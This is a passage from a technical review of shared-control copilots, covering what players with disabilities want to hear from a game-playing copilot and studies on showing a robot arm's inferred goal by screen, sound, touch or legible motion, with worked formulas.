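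Many of the plans concerned the kick-off, when both cars race for a ball in the centre. The kick-off suits planning because everyone knows what is about to happen and the best opening is always much the same. The copilot told P4 to be ready to boost. With P8, the copilot controlled all the commands the opening needed, so he just told her what he was going to do.

### What they asked of the software

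P8 made the most specific request for a cue. She wanted signs on the screen, such as arrows, to show that the copilot was about to intervene. This is hard to provide because Nexto computes an action from the current state of the game and carries it out at once, so it has no list of coming moves to display. To give half a second's notice, a designer would have to delay each action by that long or add software to predict what Nexto will do. With the delay, Nexto would be acting on decisions four to seven steps out of date. It is easier to add such a cue to a copilot that reaches for a cup, because it keeps an inferred goal for seconds at a time.

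P12 imagined a copilot that would offer unprompted feedback in ordinary language. She didn't think this was essential for playing, but expected it to make the copilot's intentions much easier to understand. She also wanted to discuss strategy with the copilot as she would with a teammate, and have it ask whether it should do one thing or another. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) reports that five participants in a slower problem-solving task also wanted explanations of the AI's moves.

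P10 asked the supervisor about the copilot's strategy because he wanted to anticipate its actions. He also proposed a solution that needs no conversation. The player would set up several styles of support beforehand and step through them with a spare button on the controller. After selecting a defensive style, for example, the player would have a good idea of what the copilot was likely to do for the next minute.

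Several requests were for a way to tell the copilot something. P3, P4 and P5 wanted to give it voice commands, which P5 considered essential. He could involve the human copilot in his tactics, but with the software, he said, "I could only hope that it would do them at the right moment." He added that the copilot should understand synonyms and paraphrases. Commands also remove some of the pilot's guesswork, since a player who has just ordered a jump doesn't need an arrow to announce it and won't wonder who caused it.

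Voice commands take time, however. *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) describes a virtual-reality puzzle in which an AI companion pushes stones onto coloured circles. In one mode the player gives it orders, and in another the two agree on a plan and carry it out together. In a pilot study with ten volunteers, the companion correctly carried out 46 of 48 spoken orders at the first attempt. It took one to three seconds to respond to an order and three to five seconds to reply in a discussion. The volunteers did not report much frustration with the wait, perhaps because an icon showed the companion's state.

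A three-second delay is far too long for a spoken order to jump in *Rocket League*, where the ball, unlike a stone, keeps moving. The player's copilot would make at least 24 more decisions in that time. The delay is partly due to the language model that Zhang and colleagues used, a version of GPT-4 from April 2024. A small program that recognises only a few fixed words could respond faster. For now, speech suits instructions that remain valid for a while, such as staying near the goal.

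The main study, with 24 players, also tested a companion that solved the whole puzzle alone. In this mode, players didn't need to coordinate with the companion and had the lowest workload, but they found it less enjoyable and felt less autonomy.

Two players in the *Rocket League* study wanted feedback on their own play. P11 kept forgetting to boost and would have liked the software to remind him, as the human copilot had. P3 wanted the copilot to watch how she played, suggest improvements, and learn her usual errors so that it could correct for them.

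### How much weight these requests can bear

Only three of the 13 players (P6, P8 and P12) proposed cues to clarify what the copilot was doing, but many more wanted to communicate with it in some way. The study is evidence that players missed conversation with the copilot, but not that most of them wanted arrows or a running commentary.

None of the participants had tried the features they asked for. Each had used the software for about five minutes and was then asked what to improve, which invites suggestions. It takes experiments on displays, sounds and touch to find out whether the requested cues help.

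The small number of requests could also understate the need for cues. Six players forgot who controlled what or credited the wrong partner, but only two of them, P6 and P12, asked for cues. P5 thought the copilot's jump was his own, so he had no reason to ask for one. Mascetti and colleagues recommend that a copilot show in real time which actions it is performing and why. They base the recommendation to show which actions mainly on the mistakes they observed, which support it better than the number of requests would.

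### What experienced pairs have worked out

People who regularly play with a human copilot have had more time to find out what they need to hear. *Shared Control for Game Accessibility* (Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who had experience of playing this way: players with disabilities, their copilots, and accessibility experts. Some had more than one of these roles. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and first covered playing with human copilots. The interviewers then described a software copilot in deliberately vague terms and asked what it should do.

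None of the 14 participants had used a software copilot, so they could draw on experience when discussing human partners but were guessing about software. The same research group ran the *Rocket League* experiment, and the two studies may share participants, since both recruited through the same association in Milan and included members of a weekly gaming group. Agreement between them is therefore weaker support than agreement between unrelated studies.

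Three players who always played with the same partner had gradually replaced sentences with short commands, which they found more efficient and less tiring. One of them, who is blind, said his copilot guided him through fights with phrases such as "clear left" and "swoop". This helped him get through some particularly complex sequences, and the copilot rarely had to take over the controls. Two other players said short commands mattered most in fast games. In slower games, they talked at greater length and made decisions together.

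An experiment on spoken alerts supports the idea that a machine can be brief too. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to monitor four delivery drones. The screen showed 24 constantly changing numbers, and participants had to click any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. One voice assistant then announced each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low". The other kept a model of what the participant already knew and could shorten this to "battery low" when the briefing had given them reason to expect it.

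The second assistant relies on a standard account of how listeners interpret an incomplete message:

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) · P(p)

Here p is a possible meaning, u is what the speaker says, and P(p) is how likely the listener thought p was beforehand. S(u | p) is how likely a speaker would be to choose those words for that meaning, and L(p | u) is what the listener believes after hearing them. Suppose the briefing leads a participant to think that if a battery fails, there is an 85% chance that it is drone 3's and a 5% chance for each of the others. The words "battery low" fit all four drones equally well, so the participant remains 85% sure that the alert means drone 3. Without the briefing, the participant would give each drone a 25% chance, and the assistant would need to say the drone's number.

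Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and sooner. A full alert takes 1.5 to 3 times as long to speak, so the assistant that used short alerts had time to mention more problems, and its users detected more of them. However, this assistant also chose which problems to mention and in what order, and the participants were monitoring drones rather than steering them. Still, the result fits what the interviewed players had found. A short command works when the listener already has a good idea of what it might mean. Regular partners learn this by playing together, but a new pilot would need a briefing or some practice with the copilot's vocabulary.

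The blind player needed his copilot to describe what was happening in the game and say which actions the copilot was performing. He wanted the same from software. He preferred descriptions to instructions because they let him decide which enemy to attack. If the copilot just told him when to shoot, he asked, "where's the fun in that?" He also said the copilot's knowledge of the game matters, because being told what type of enemy is in the distance lets him plan, and without that he is left frightened and guessing.

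He did not always prefer descriptions, since he was glad of the instruction "swoop" in a difficult fight. He seems to have wanted descriptions when he had time to choose and instructions when he didn't. The same could apply to sighted pilots whose eyes are busy, although the study doesn't show this.

Several interviewees wanted the copilot to notice when a player was stuck and offer a hint, but two of them added that it shouldn't give away the solution. One of the two, who helps run the weekly gaming group, described suggesting that the players go back in case they had missed something. They would then find the handle themselves.

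**Channels other than speech.** One player who has difficulty speaking communicates with his human copilot partly through eye contact. He warned that voice control could be slow and could exclude some people, and he suggested teaching the software personal commands. Another interviewee proposed a brain-computer interface for fast games. Ahmetovic and colleagues add other options, such as head movements, gaze, mouth sounds, and a spare controller button for telling the copilot to aim at the nearest enemy on the right.

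The researchers also recommend that the copilot respond through icons, sounds, lights or vibration, depending on the user's preferences. Neither study reports a player asking for vibration, so evidence for it has to come from tests.

**Interventions that seem arbitrary.** An accessibility specialist who also acts as a copilot worried that software might misjudge the player's objective, which would make its interventions seem arbitrary. Players who could not anticipate the copilot would also feel less in control. He gave the example of a shooting game in which the player chooses the targets and the copilot pulls the trigger. It is unclear how the copilot would know when to fire, or what would stop it from using up all the ammunition. Two other experts shared his concern and doubted that software could reliably work out what a player wants in an open-ended game, where many actions make sense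 at any moment.

The interviewees suggested two remedies. One was to set rules before play, such as a ban on wasting ammunition, for what the copilot may do unasked. The other was for the copilot to check that it had understood the player's intention. Ahmetovic and colleagues add that this check must not interrupt the flow of the game, so the copilot can only check during pauses or ask questions that the player can answer with one button.

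### Matching requests to questions and time

Most of these requests fall under the three questions that airline pilots asked about their automation, but users in shared control also ask, "Who did that?" A designer also has to know how much time the pilot has to take in the answer. The table below uses the delays that Zhang and colleagues measured for voice commands and strategy talk. The other times are estimates based on the pace of *Rocket League* and a speaking rate of about 0.4 seconds a word. A slower task would allow more time. Labels such as P8 refer to players in the *Rocket League* study.

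| Request | Who made it | Question it answers | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow before the copilot intervenes | P8 | What will it do next? | Under a second, while steering |
| Unprompted feedback in ordinary language | P12 | What is it doing, and why? | One or two words during play, a sentence at a pause |
| Naming the copilot's actions as it performs them | Blind interviewee | Who did that? What is it doing? | One or two words, during the action or just after it |
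| Describing the scene and leaving the decision to the player | Blind interviewee | None about the copilot; the player learns what is happening in the game | A second or two before the player has to choose |
| Talking about strategy | P10, P12 | What will it do next, and why? | Before play or at a stoppage, with 3–5 seconds for each reply |
| Voice commands in free wording | P3, P4, P5 | What will it do next? The pilot decides | 1–3 seconds before the copilot responds, too slow for a jump |
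| Short commands agreed in advance | Interviewed players | What will it do next? The pilot decides | About half a second to say, plus the time to recognise it |
| Personal or non-verbal commands | Interviewee with speech difficulties | What will it do next? The pilot decides | A glance or a button press during play |
| Button to change the style of support | P10 | What will it do next? The choice narrows the possibilities | One press during play, with the setup done beforehand |
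| Rules on what the copilot may do unasked | Two interviewees | What will it do next? | Several minutes, before play |
| Reminders and advice about the player's own play | P3, P11 | None about the copilot | One word during play, fuller advice after the match |

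## Showing the inferred goal on screen, by sound or by touch

Researchers have mostly used robot arms to test the kinds of cues that the *Rocket League* players requested. Designers have to decide whether to convey only the inferred goal or the probability that each object is the goal, and whether to use a screen, a headset, a voice or touch.

A sparse display, which names only the most likely goal, doesn't show how close the decision was. It shows "cup" whether the copilot gives the cup a 95% probability and the bottle 5%, or the cup 55% and the bottle 45%. In the second case, one more nudge of the joystick could reverse the inference. A rich display, which shows the probability of each goal, distinguishes the two cases, but the pilot has to read it while steering.

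### One controller and four displays

Earlier studies had usually tested one kind of display on one particular controller, which makes it hard to compare displays. Belsare and colleagues kept the controller fixed and varied only the feedback, which they write as

z_t = φ(m, r; ĝ_t, b_t)

Here z_t is what the pilot sees or hears at time t, ĝ_t is the inferred goal and b_t is the belief. The channel m is visual or auditory, and the richness r is sparse or rich. The controller, which came from the group's earlier paper, *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), finds objects through a camera on the arm, so their locations don't have to be entered by hand.

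| Display | While the pilot reaches for an object | After the grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, sparse | One box around the inferred object | A highlight on the most likely place to put it |
| Visual, rich | A box around every candidate, with its name and confidence score, coloured from red (low) to green (high) | All candidate places with their confidence scores |
| Auditory, sparse | The name of the inferred object, spoken only when the inference changes | The name of the most likely place |
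| Auditory, rich | A sentence giving the name and confidence of each object above 40% | The same for places above 40% |

The pictures appeared on a tablet and the speech came through headphones. The 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, steered the arm with a game controller. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, six objects cluttered the table, and participants had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can into three recycling bins, in that order. Everyone did both tasks under six conditions: the four displays, the same assistance without feedback, and manual control.

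### Measuring whether pilot and copilot agree

Goal alignment is the share of the time during which the inferred goal matched the pilot's real one:

alignment = (1/T) Σ [ĝ_t = g*]

T is the number of time steps, g* is the pilot's goal, and the bracket counts 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't. Belsare and colleagues also counted how often the inferred goal changed:

switches = Σ [ĝ_t ≠ ĝ_{t−1}]

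Suppose a pilot takes ten seconds to reach for a cup. If the copilot infers the bottle for two seconds and then the cup for the other eight, alignment is 80% with one switch. A copilot that flickers between the two objects could also reach 80%, but with a dozen switches. One that infers the bottle throughout has no switches but 0% alignment, so both numbers are needed.

Belsare and colleagues call the switches in the arm's inferred goal "corrective inputs". They reason that the controller and the scene were the same in every feedback condition, so any difference in switching came from how people moved the joystick. That is fair, but counting switches would miss the effort of a pilot who struggles against the arm for several seconds without changing its inference.

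All four displays beat silent assistance on both measures, in both tasks. The two visual displays reduced switching the most, but the differences between the four were not significant. With 25 people, a modest difference between them could have gone unnoticed. Showing the inferred goal alone clearly helped, and adding the rest of the belief did not measurably improve coordination.

### Trust and preference followed a different pattern

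Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each condition. In the cluttered sorting task, the single box raised the average from 4.56 to 5.52, the only significant increase in either task. In the shelving task, it raised the average from 4.40 to 5.28, which is nearly as large a gain but was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is therefore better evidence that the box builds trust than that it does so only in clutter. We also can't tell from the averages whether trust was calibrated, because participants gave one rating for a whole condition, including the moments when the copilot was wrong.

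Preferences changed more between the tasks:

| Preferred condition | Shelving (people out of 25) | Sorting (people out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 1 | 2 |
| Assistance without feedback | 2 | 1 |
| One spoken label | 3 | 4 |
| Spoken confidences | 0 | 2 |
| One box | 6 | 12 |
| All candidates with confidences | 13 | 4 |

The rich visual display was the favourite of 52% of participants in the shelving task but only 16% in the sorting task, where 48% preferred the single box. With six objects on the table, the rich display could show six boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. One participant liked seeing the scores while shelving but ignored the labels and scores while sorting. Ignoring them did little harm, presumably because the greenest box still marked the inferred goal. The tasks differed in more than clutter, so other differences may also have affected which display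 participants preferred.

### Why spoken confidences were so unpopular

Rich speech improved alignment and reduced switching, but almost no participants wanted it. One found it so distracting that they could not concentrate on the task.

A listener has to hear words in order, whereas a viewer can skip most of a detailed picture. In Belsare and colleagues' example, the copilot announces that it is 60 percent confident that the pilot wants the bottle and 40 percent confident about the cup. The sentence has 21 words, and "bottle" is the eleventh. At 0.4 seconds a word, the pilot waits more than four seconds to hear it while the arm keeps moving. The inference may also change before the sentence ends, in which case another sentence follows. With sparse speech, the copilot says only "bottle", which takes about half a second.

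Another problem is that at most two objects can exceed the 40% threshold, because the probabilities add up to 100%. If the copilot assigns equal probability to three objects, none exceeds it, and the pilot hears nothing when guidance would help the copilot most. A short phrase such as "bottle, maybe cup" would be quicker and could also cover cases where objects are almost equally likely, but Belsare and colleagues did not test such phrases. Spoken reasons take even longer and raise separate questions of wording and timing.

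The few participants who chose sparse speech had good reason, because it let them keep watching the arm instead of looking back and forth between the table and the tablet.

### Why people steer better when they can see the inference

Since the controller was identical, the improvement in alignment must have come from the pilots. Without feedback, a pilot doesn't know what information the copilot still lacks. If a cup stands behind a bottle, pushing forward is consistent with reaching for either one. A pilot who wants the cup but sees a box around the bottle knows that pushing forward isn't enough, and can steer to one side until the box moves to the cup.

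The opposite problem arises when the copilot has inferred the right goal but users keep steering because they can't tell that it has. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this problem and tries to solve it through the robot arm's movement.

Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, had already studied how people respond when they can see the robot's belief. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of an animated arm's movement and chose whether to guide it or let it continue. Ten others steered a real arm towards a green cube. People in both studies gave less input when a screen displayed the belief as percentages. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people let the robot continue when it is right and intervene when it is wrong. Their reported significance tests are for the overall reduction in input, so the evidence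 that people let the robot continue is more direct than the evidence that they intervene.

This change in behaviour matters to the copilot too, because a push means something different once the pilot can see the belief. The researchers built this into the copilot's model of the person. In the usual model, a person who wants goal θ chooses an input a to keep this cost low:

Q = dist(s + a, θ) − dist(s, θ) + ‖a‖

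The first two terms measure how far the input moves the arm from θ, and the last is the effort of pushing. The arm's current position is s. For a copilot that displays its belief b(θ), they changed the effort term:

Q = dist(s + a, θ) − dist(s, θ) + b(θ)‖a‖

Pushing towards a goal that the screen already shows as likely is now a waste of effort, so a person who pushes anyway probably wants something else. The copilot then multiplies the old probability of each goal by exp(−βQ), where β is how carefully it assumes the person steers, and rescales the results to add up to one.

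For example, suppose the screen shows 80% for the bottle and 20% for the cup. The pilot pushes one unit straight towards the cup, which leaves the distance to the bottle about the same. In the usual model, the cost is −1 + 1 = 0 if the pilot wants the cup and 0 + 1 = 1 if the pilot wants the bottle. With β = 1, the odds of the cup rise by a factor of e (about 2.7), and its probability rises to 40%. In the revised model, the costs are −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. The odds rise by a factor of about 5 and the cup's probability rises to 55%, so the inferred goal switches to the cup after a single push.

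The revised copilot also takes more control while the pilot's hand is off the joystick and gives it back when the pilot pushes. Twelve people used it for three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker. They needed fewer inputs than with the standard copilot and gave better ratings for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The comparison changed both how the copilot interprets pushes and how it shifts control, so some of the reduction in inputs may come from the shifts in control. Belsare and colleagues kept the learning rule unchanged and still found better alignment, so the display can help by itself.

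### Putting the goal into the scene

A tablet makes the pilot look away from the arm. Augmented reality avoids this by drawing graphics over the real scene, usually through a headset. An early wheelchair study, *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* by Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, gave drivers a pair of arrows, green for the joystick command and red for the command the wheelchair carried out after the software corrected it. Drivers could also see the predicted path on the floor, green circles where that path met an obstacle, and a rear-view picture. In this pilot study with 16 able-bodied people, the most popular graphic was the rear view, which makes reversing easier but doesn't show the copilot's intentions.

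Zolotas and Demiris later used the same kind of headset in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (2020) and found that the graphics helped people recover faster when the wheelchair didn't respond as they expected. Neither wheelchair study covers the choice between a cup and a bottle, because the software avoided obstacles and didn't infer a destination.

Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, tested a copilot that inferred the user's goal. All 27 participants wore headsets while steering a robot arm to pick up four objects. One group saw no graphics about the copilot. Another saw a sphere around any object whose probability of being the goal passed 50%. The third saw the sphere plus a series of ghostly grippers marking the copilot's planned path. Each participant tried three levels of assistance, with the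 weight on the copilot's command ranging from 0.25 to 0.99.

| Measure | No graphics | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a successful grasp with no input from the pilot | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Rated predictability (1–5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Usability score (0–100) | 63 | 65 | 77 |

Showing the goal and path together significantly increased hands-off time and predictability, but not usability. The sphere alone had no significant effect on any measure, though with only nine people in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected. Brooks and Szafir measured whether people were willing to let go of the joystick. An arm sometimes has to swing away from an object because of the limits of its joints, and a pilot who sees the path has less reason to grab the joystick when this happens, while a sphere around the right object doesn't explain the swing. The later finding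 that one box is enough comes from a different measure, because Belsare and colleagues tested whether the copilot had the right goal, and a pilot only needs to know the goal to correct it.

A more recent headset display concerns force rather than goals. Under impedance control, an arm behaves as though a spring connected it to an invisible target position, and it presses harder the further the target lies beyond the surface it is touching. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) reports that 17 people lifted objects 24% faster when they could see this target. The display made no difference when they slid objects, which did not require them to regulate the force.

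### Feeling the copilot's correction

Touch can reach a pilot whose eyes and ears are busy. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) notes that touch suits instant corrections because people respond to a force by reflex, as drivers do when a lane-keeping system turns the wheel. It also cites a study in which users accepted touch feedback more readily when it was combined with visual feedback.

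Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, used force to reveal what the software had changed. Twelve people flew a simulated drone through a forest to photograph four targets. The software replaced any dangerous command with the nearest safe one, and a motorised stylus pushed the pilot's hand with a force

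F = K(u_safe − u_h)

where u_h is the pilot's command, u_safe is the command the drone carried out, and K sets the strength. The pilot thus felt the gap between the two, which otherwise shows up only in the log. Without any help, pilots crashed in 26 of 48 flights. If they felt the force but the software did not override them, they crashed in 8. With the override there were no crashes, whether or not they felt a force, but the force brought their commands significantly closer to the safe ones.

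Some of the agreement may be mechanical, because the stylus was pushing pilots' hands in the direction that counted as agreement, so agreement alone doesn't show that they understood the software better. Pilots did rank the conditions with force highest for awareness of their surroundings, which a push alone would not explain. But this kind of force, like the drift of an arm, conveys a correction and not the goal behind it.

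Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, bring the inferred goal into the force. While the copilot is unsure, the arm resists the pilot's movement by an amount that depends on direction:

d = d₁ − d₂ cos φ

φ is the angle between the pilot's push and the copilot's preferred direction. The base resistance d₁ stays fixed, at 2 in the study, while d₂ grows with confidence. When confidence is half the threshold for changing modes, d₂ is 1, so the arm's resistance is 1 in the copilot's preferred direction and 3 in the opposite direction. Once confidence passes the threshold, a springlike pull replaces the resistance, and it is strongest when the pilot pushes in the copilot's preferred direction.

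Twelve people used this system to pick up stationery, sometimes changing their target halfway or wavering between two. The researchers measured disagreement as the angle between the person's commands and the copilot's. Ordinary shared autonomy did not reduce disagreement compared with manual control, and increased it when people wavered. The new system reduced disagreement significantly, and ten of the twelve preferred it. It worked with an ordinary game controller as well as a force-feedback stylus, so part of the message came from seeing how sluggish or lively the arm was. As with the drone, a pull towards the copilot's choice can bring the person's commands into line even if they don't understand its goal. The researchers also didn't test a simple box on a screen, so the study doesn't show that resistance communicates a goal better than a box would.

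### When the pilot is looking elsewhere

A display only helps a pilot who is looking at it. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) had ten people guide a robot arm while playing a game on a screen at right angles to it. In one condition, a headset showed the copilot's likely paths, which turned orange as they became more likely and faded as they became less likely. In another, a wristband squeezed the wrist when the copilot needed help and vibrated to suggest a direction, for example at the top and bottom for "up or down". A third condition combined the headset and wristband, and a fourth showed the copilot's belief and written alerts on the game screen.

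To decide when to squeeze, the copilot calculated how much it stood to lose by carrying on without help:

C = Σ b(g) [Q_g(a_g) − Q_g(a_r)]

For each goal g, the bracket compares the best action for that goal, a_g, with the action the copilot was about to take, a_r. Q_g is the value of an action for reaching g, defined here as the negative of the squared distance remaining after the action. For example, a cup and a bottle might be six centimetres apart and equally likely to be the goal, with the arm moving one centimetre at a time towards the point midway between them. At 30 centimetres from that point, C is about 0.3, because moving straight ahead suits both goals. At three centimetres it is about 2.5, because the best move towards either object is now well to one side. With a threshold between these values, the copilot would not disturb the pilot until the choice of object matters.

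The headset alone did not significantly reduce the time people spent steering. With the wristband, they scored higher in the game because they could stop watching the arm until it needed their input. Written alerts on the game screen did not free their attention as much. People spent the least time steering with the headset and wristband together, which also gave the highest teaching efficiency (the copilot's final belief in the right goal divided by steering time). Several participants disliked wearing the headset, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen with a wristband might work about as well if the pilot can easily see the screen.

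Newer wristbands use touch to send a small set of symbols. *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (Huang, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026) divides the robot's states into confirmations and exceptions, and signals them with abstract patterns of pressure or vibration instead of imitating what the gripper touches. This suits a copilot, because the pilot needs to know whether to let go ("I have your goal") or steer ("I am unsure"). There is little settled advice on such designs, which Sanfilippo attributes partly to evidence on touch being scattered across research communities.

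### Choosing the content and the channel

The studies support a default of one clear marker on the inferred goal, which the designer can then adapt:

1. Count the plausible goals in a typical scene. With two or three well-separated objects, add the alternatives and their confidence scores if the pilot wants them. In clutter, keep to one marker and let the pilot call up the rest during a pause. The number of objects at which people stop reading the scores is unknown, so try the display on the most crowded scene the copilot will face.

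2. Decide whether the pilot is supposed to correct the copilot or let it work. The goal is enough for a correction. If the pilot should take their hands off, show the path as well, especially when the arm has to make a detour.

3. Find out where the pilot's eyes are during the hardest part of the task. If the pilot steers by a camera picture, draw the box on that picture. If they watch the arm itself, use a headset they can tolerate or a single spoken word. If they are doing something else, use a squeeze or vibration to call them back, and have the goal on display when they look up.

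4. Choose when the cue should change. Announcing every flicker of the inference makes speech unbearable, so wait until a new goal has led for a moment. Each tenth of a second of waiting also delays the pilot's correction, so the wait should be shorter for a fast arm. When no goal leads clearly, say so with a cue of its own, such as a vibration or the word "unsure".

5. Fit the channel to the person's senses. A blind pilot needs the goal by voice or touch, and a deaf pilot needs it by sight or touch. Someone with a spinal cord injury may not feel a wristband, so the vibration has to go where they have sensation. Colour alone is a poor code for confidence, because many people cannot tell red from green. A pilot who already relies on sound to follow the task may prefer vibration to another voice.

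6. Try the cue on the people who will use it, since novices can misread even a simple picture. Belsare and colleagues still list users with motor impairments as future work, and the wheelchair pilot study used able-bodied drivers. A headset that a student wears for half an hour may be impossible for someone who cannot adjust it without help.

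## Letting the copilot's movement reveal its goal

Someone steering a robot arm is usually watching it, so if the arm's path made the copilot's inferred goal obvious, the pilot could learn it without a tablet, headset or wristband. Ordinary reaches seldom do this, because a planner normally computes a short, safe path, and the short paths to two neighbouring objects start out almost the same.

### Predictable and legible motion

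*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced the formal distinction between legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A longer account, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, but take more care over a note that someone else has to read.

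With one object on the table, a direct reach is both predictable and legible. With two objects side by side, a direct reach for the right-hand one is still predictable but no longer legible. Swinging the hand out to the right first is less predictable, but it lets an observer tell sooner which object the hand is going for.

To put numbers on this, Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient movement, with some cost C that a robot should keep low, such as the length of the path. The observer's probability for a goal G is then

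P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(here)) / exp(−V_G(start))

where V_G is the cost of the cheapest path to G from a given point. The fraction compares the path so far, plus the best way of finishing it, with the best path from the start. A goal loses probability when the movement would be a detour on the way to it. The legibility of a whole reach is the average probability of the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part:

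legibility = Σ P(G* | path up to t) · (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

Here T is the duration of the reach. The planner starts from the direct path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise this score, which makes the path bulge away from the other object. Animators exaggerate movements in the same way, but the researchers did not program exaggeration into the planner.

"Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion" compared direct reaches with legible ones, which are shaped to reveal the goal early. Its 432 participants, recruited online, watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects that were close together. Some rated how well the reach matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible reaches scored 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and correctness, against 5.73 for the direct ones and 2.5 for random guessing. The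 direct reaches matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Both effects were small.

To find out why HERB was different, the researchers asked five more people how they expected it to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to push against that object for support. A designer therefore can't assume that users expect the shortest path, especially from an unfamiliar machine.

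Exaggerating the movement helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, people recognised the goal sooner as the planner let the path stray further from the direct one, until the benefit levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the reach. They were less confident after seeing the most extreme path than after a moderate one, and more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path can stray, so that it never becomes too strange to interpret.

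### When the goal belongs to the pilot

In these experiments, the viewer had to guess the robot's goal. A goal-inferring copilot instead has to guess the pilot's goal, so the pilot wants to know whether it has guessed correctly. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues) describes this as a move from legible intent to legible belief.

This changes the planning problem. The inferred goal may switch halfway through the reach, and the pilot's next push is unknown, so the copilot can't work out a whole path in advance. Liu and colleagues' copilot chooses one small step at a time instead, 30 times a second. It first updates its belief from the pilot's latest command a_h:

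b_new(θ) ∝ π(a_h | s, θ) · b_old(θ)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person who wanted goal θ would make the movement a from position s. The copilot calculates it much as Hoegerman and colleagues' copilot did, by weighing progress against effort:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β R(a, s, θ)) / Z

R is progress towards θ minus a penalty for effort, β is again how carefully the copilot assumes the person steers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

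The copilot then applies the same model to its own possible steps. If θ* is the inferred goal, the legibility score of a step is

L(a) = log π(a | s, θ*) − log max π(a | s, θ)

where the maximum is over all the other goals. L is high if a person making that movement would much more probably want the inferred goal than its strongest rival. A score of zero means that the movement suits both equally well, and a negative score means that it suits the rival better. Finally, the copilot chooses the step that maximises

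λL(a) + Q(a)

Q is the negative of the distance that would remain to the inferred goal after a step, so it favours direct steps. The designer sets λ, the weight on legibility, and λ = 0 gives ordinary shared autonomy.

### A worked example

In this example, the arm is at (0, 0), object A is at (10, 1) and object B is at (10, −1). The copilot has inferred that the goal is A. Each step has length 1, and β is 5. Because the steps are equally long and the objects are mirror images, the effort penalty and Z cancel out. L is then 5 times the difference between the progress towards A and the progress towards B.

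A straight step towards A brings the arm 1 unit closer to A, but also 0.978 units closer to B. L is therefore 5 × 0.022, or about 0.11. Steps that veer away from B do better:

| Direction of the step | Progress towards A | Progress towards B | L | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at A (about 6°) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| 30° | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| 45° | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.13 |

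An undecided observer using this model would think A 53% likely after the straight step and 68% likely after the 45-degree step. If these were the only two candidates, the copilot would choose the 45-degree step once λ exceeded about 0.38, because that step makes 0.248 units less progress but adds 0.645 to L. With the 30-degree step also available, the copilot chooses that step when λ is between about 0.23 and 0.71, and the 45-degree step when λ is higher. The real system samples many directions in a cone around the direct one, so the arm veers further as λ rises.

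The first row also shows why the copilot has trouble inferring the pilot's goal. The same model is used to interpret both partners' movements, so a pilot who pushes straight towards A raises the copilot's belief that A is the goal from 50% to only 53%.

The designer has to tune λ again for each system, because a value that works on one robot may not suit another. Q is a distance and L has no units, so measuring the workspace in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every difference in Q ten times as large but leaves L unchanged.

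### More authority when confident and close

The pilot never sees the copilot's step on its own while pushing the stick, because the arm executes a blend of the two commands. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the weight on the copilot's command was

α = 0.4 + 0.4 · c · n

The confidence factor c is 0 while the copilot's belief in the inferred goal is 60% or less, and rises to 1 at certainty. The nearness factor n is 0 when the goal is more than 80% of the workspace's size away, and rises to 1 as the distance falls to 10%. With a belief of 80% and a distance of 45%, both factors are 0.5 and so is α. When the pilot lets go of the stick, the copilot takes over completely. With these settings, the copilot keeps 40% of the weight even when it is unsure, although Liu and colleagues describe the pilot as having full control then.

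Blending the copilot's movement with the pilot's weakens the signal. If the pilot in the worked example pushes straight at A while the copilot steps at 45 degrees, the arm moves at about 21 degrees when α is 0.4 and 37 degrees when it is 0.8. The exaggeration is therefore clearest near the goal, where Liu and colleagues think it matters most to tell objects apart. Dragan and Srinivasa's score gives more weight to the start of the reach. That seems better for a pilot, who then has more time to let go or correct the copilot. The experiments didn't compare early exaggeration with late exaggeration.

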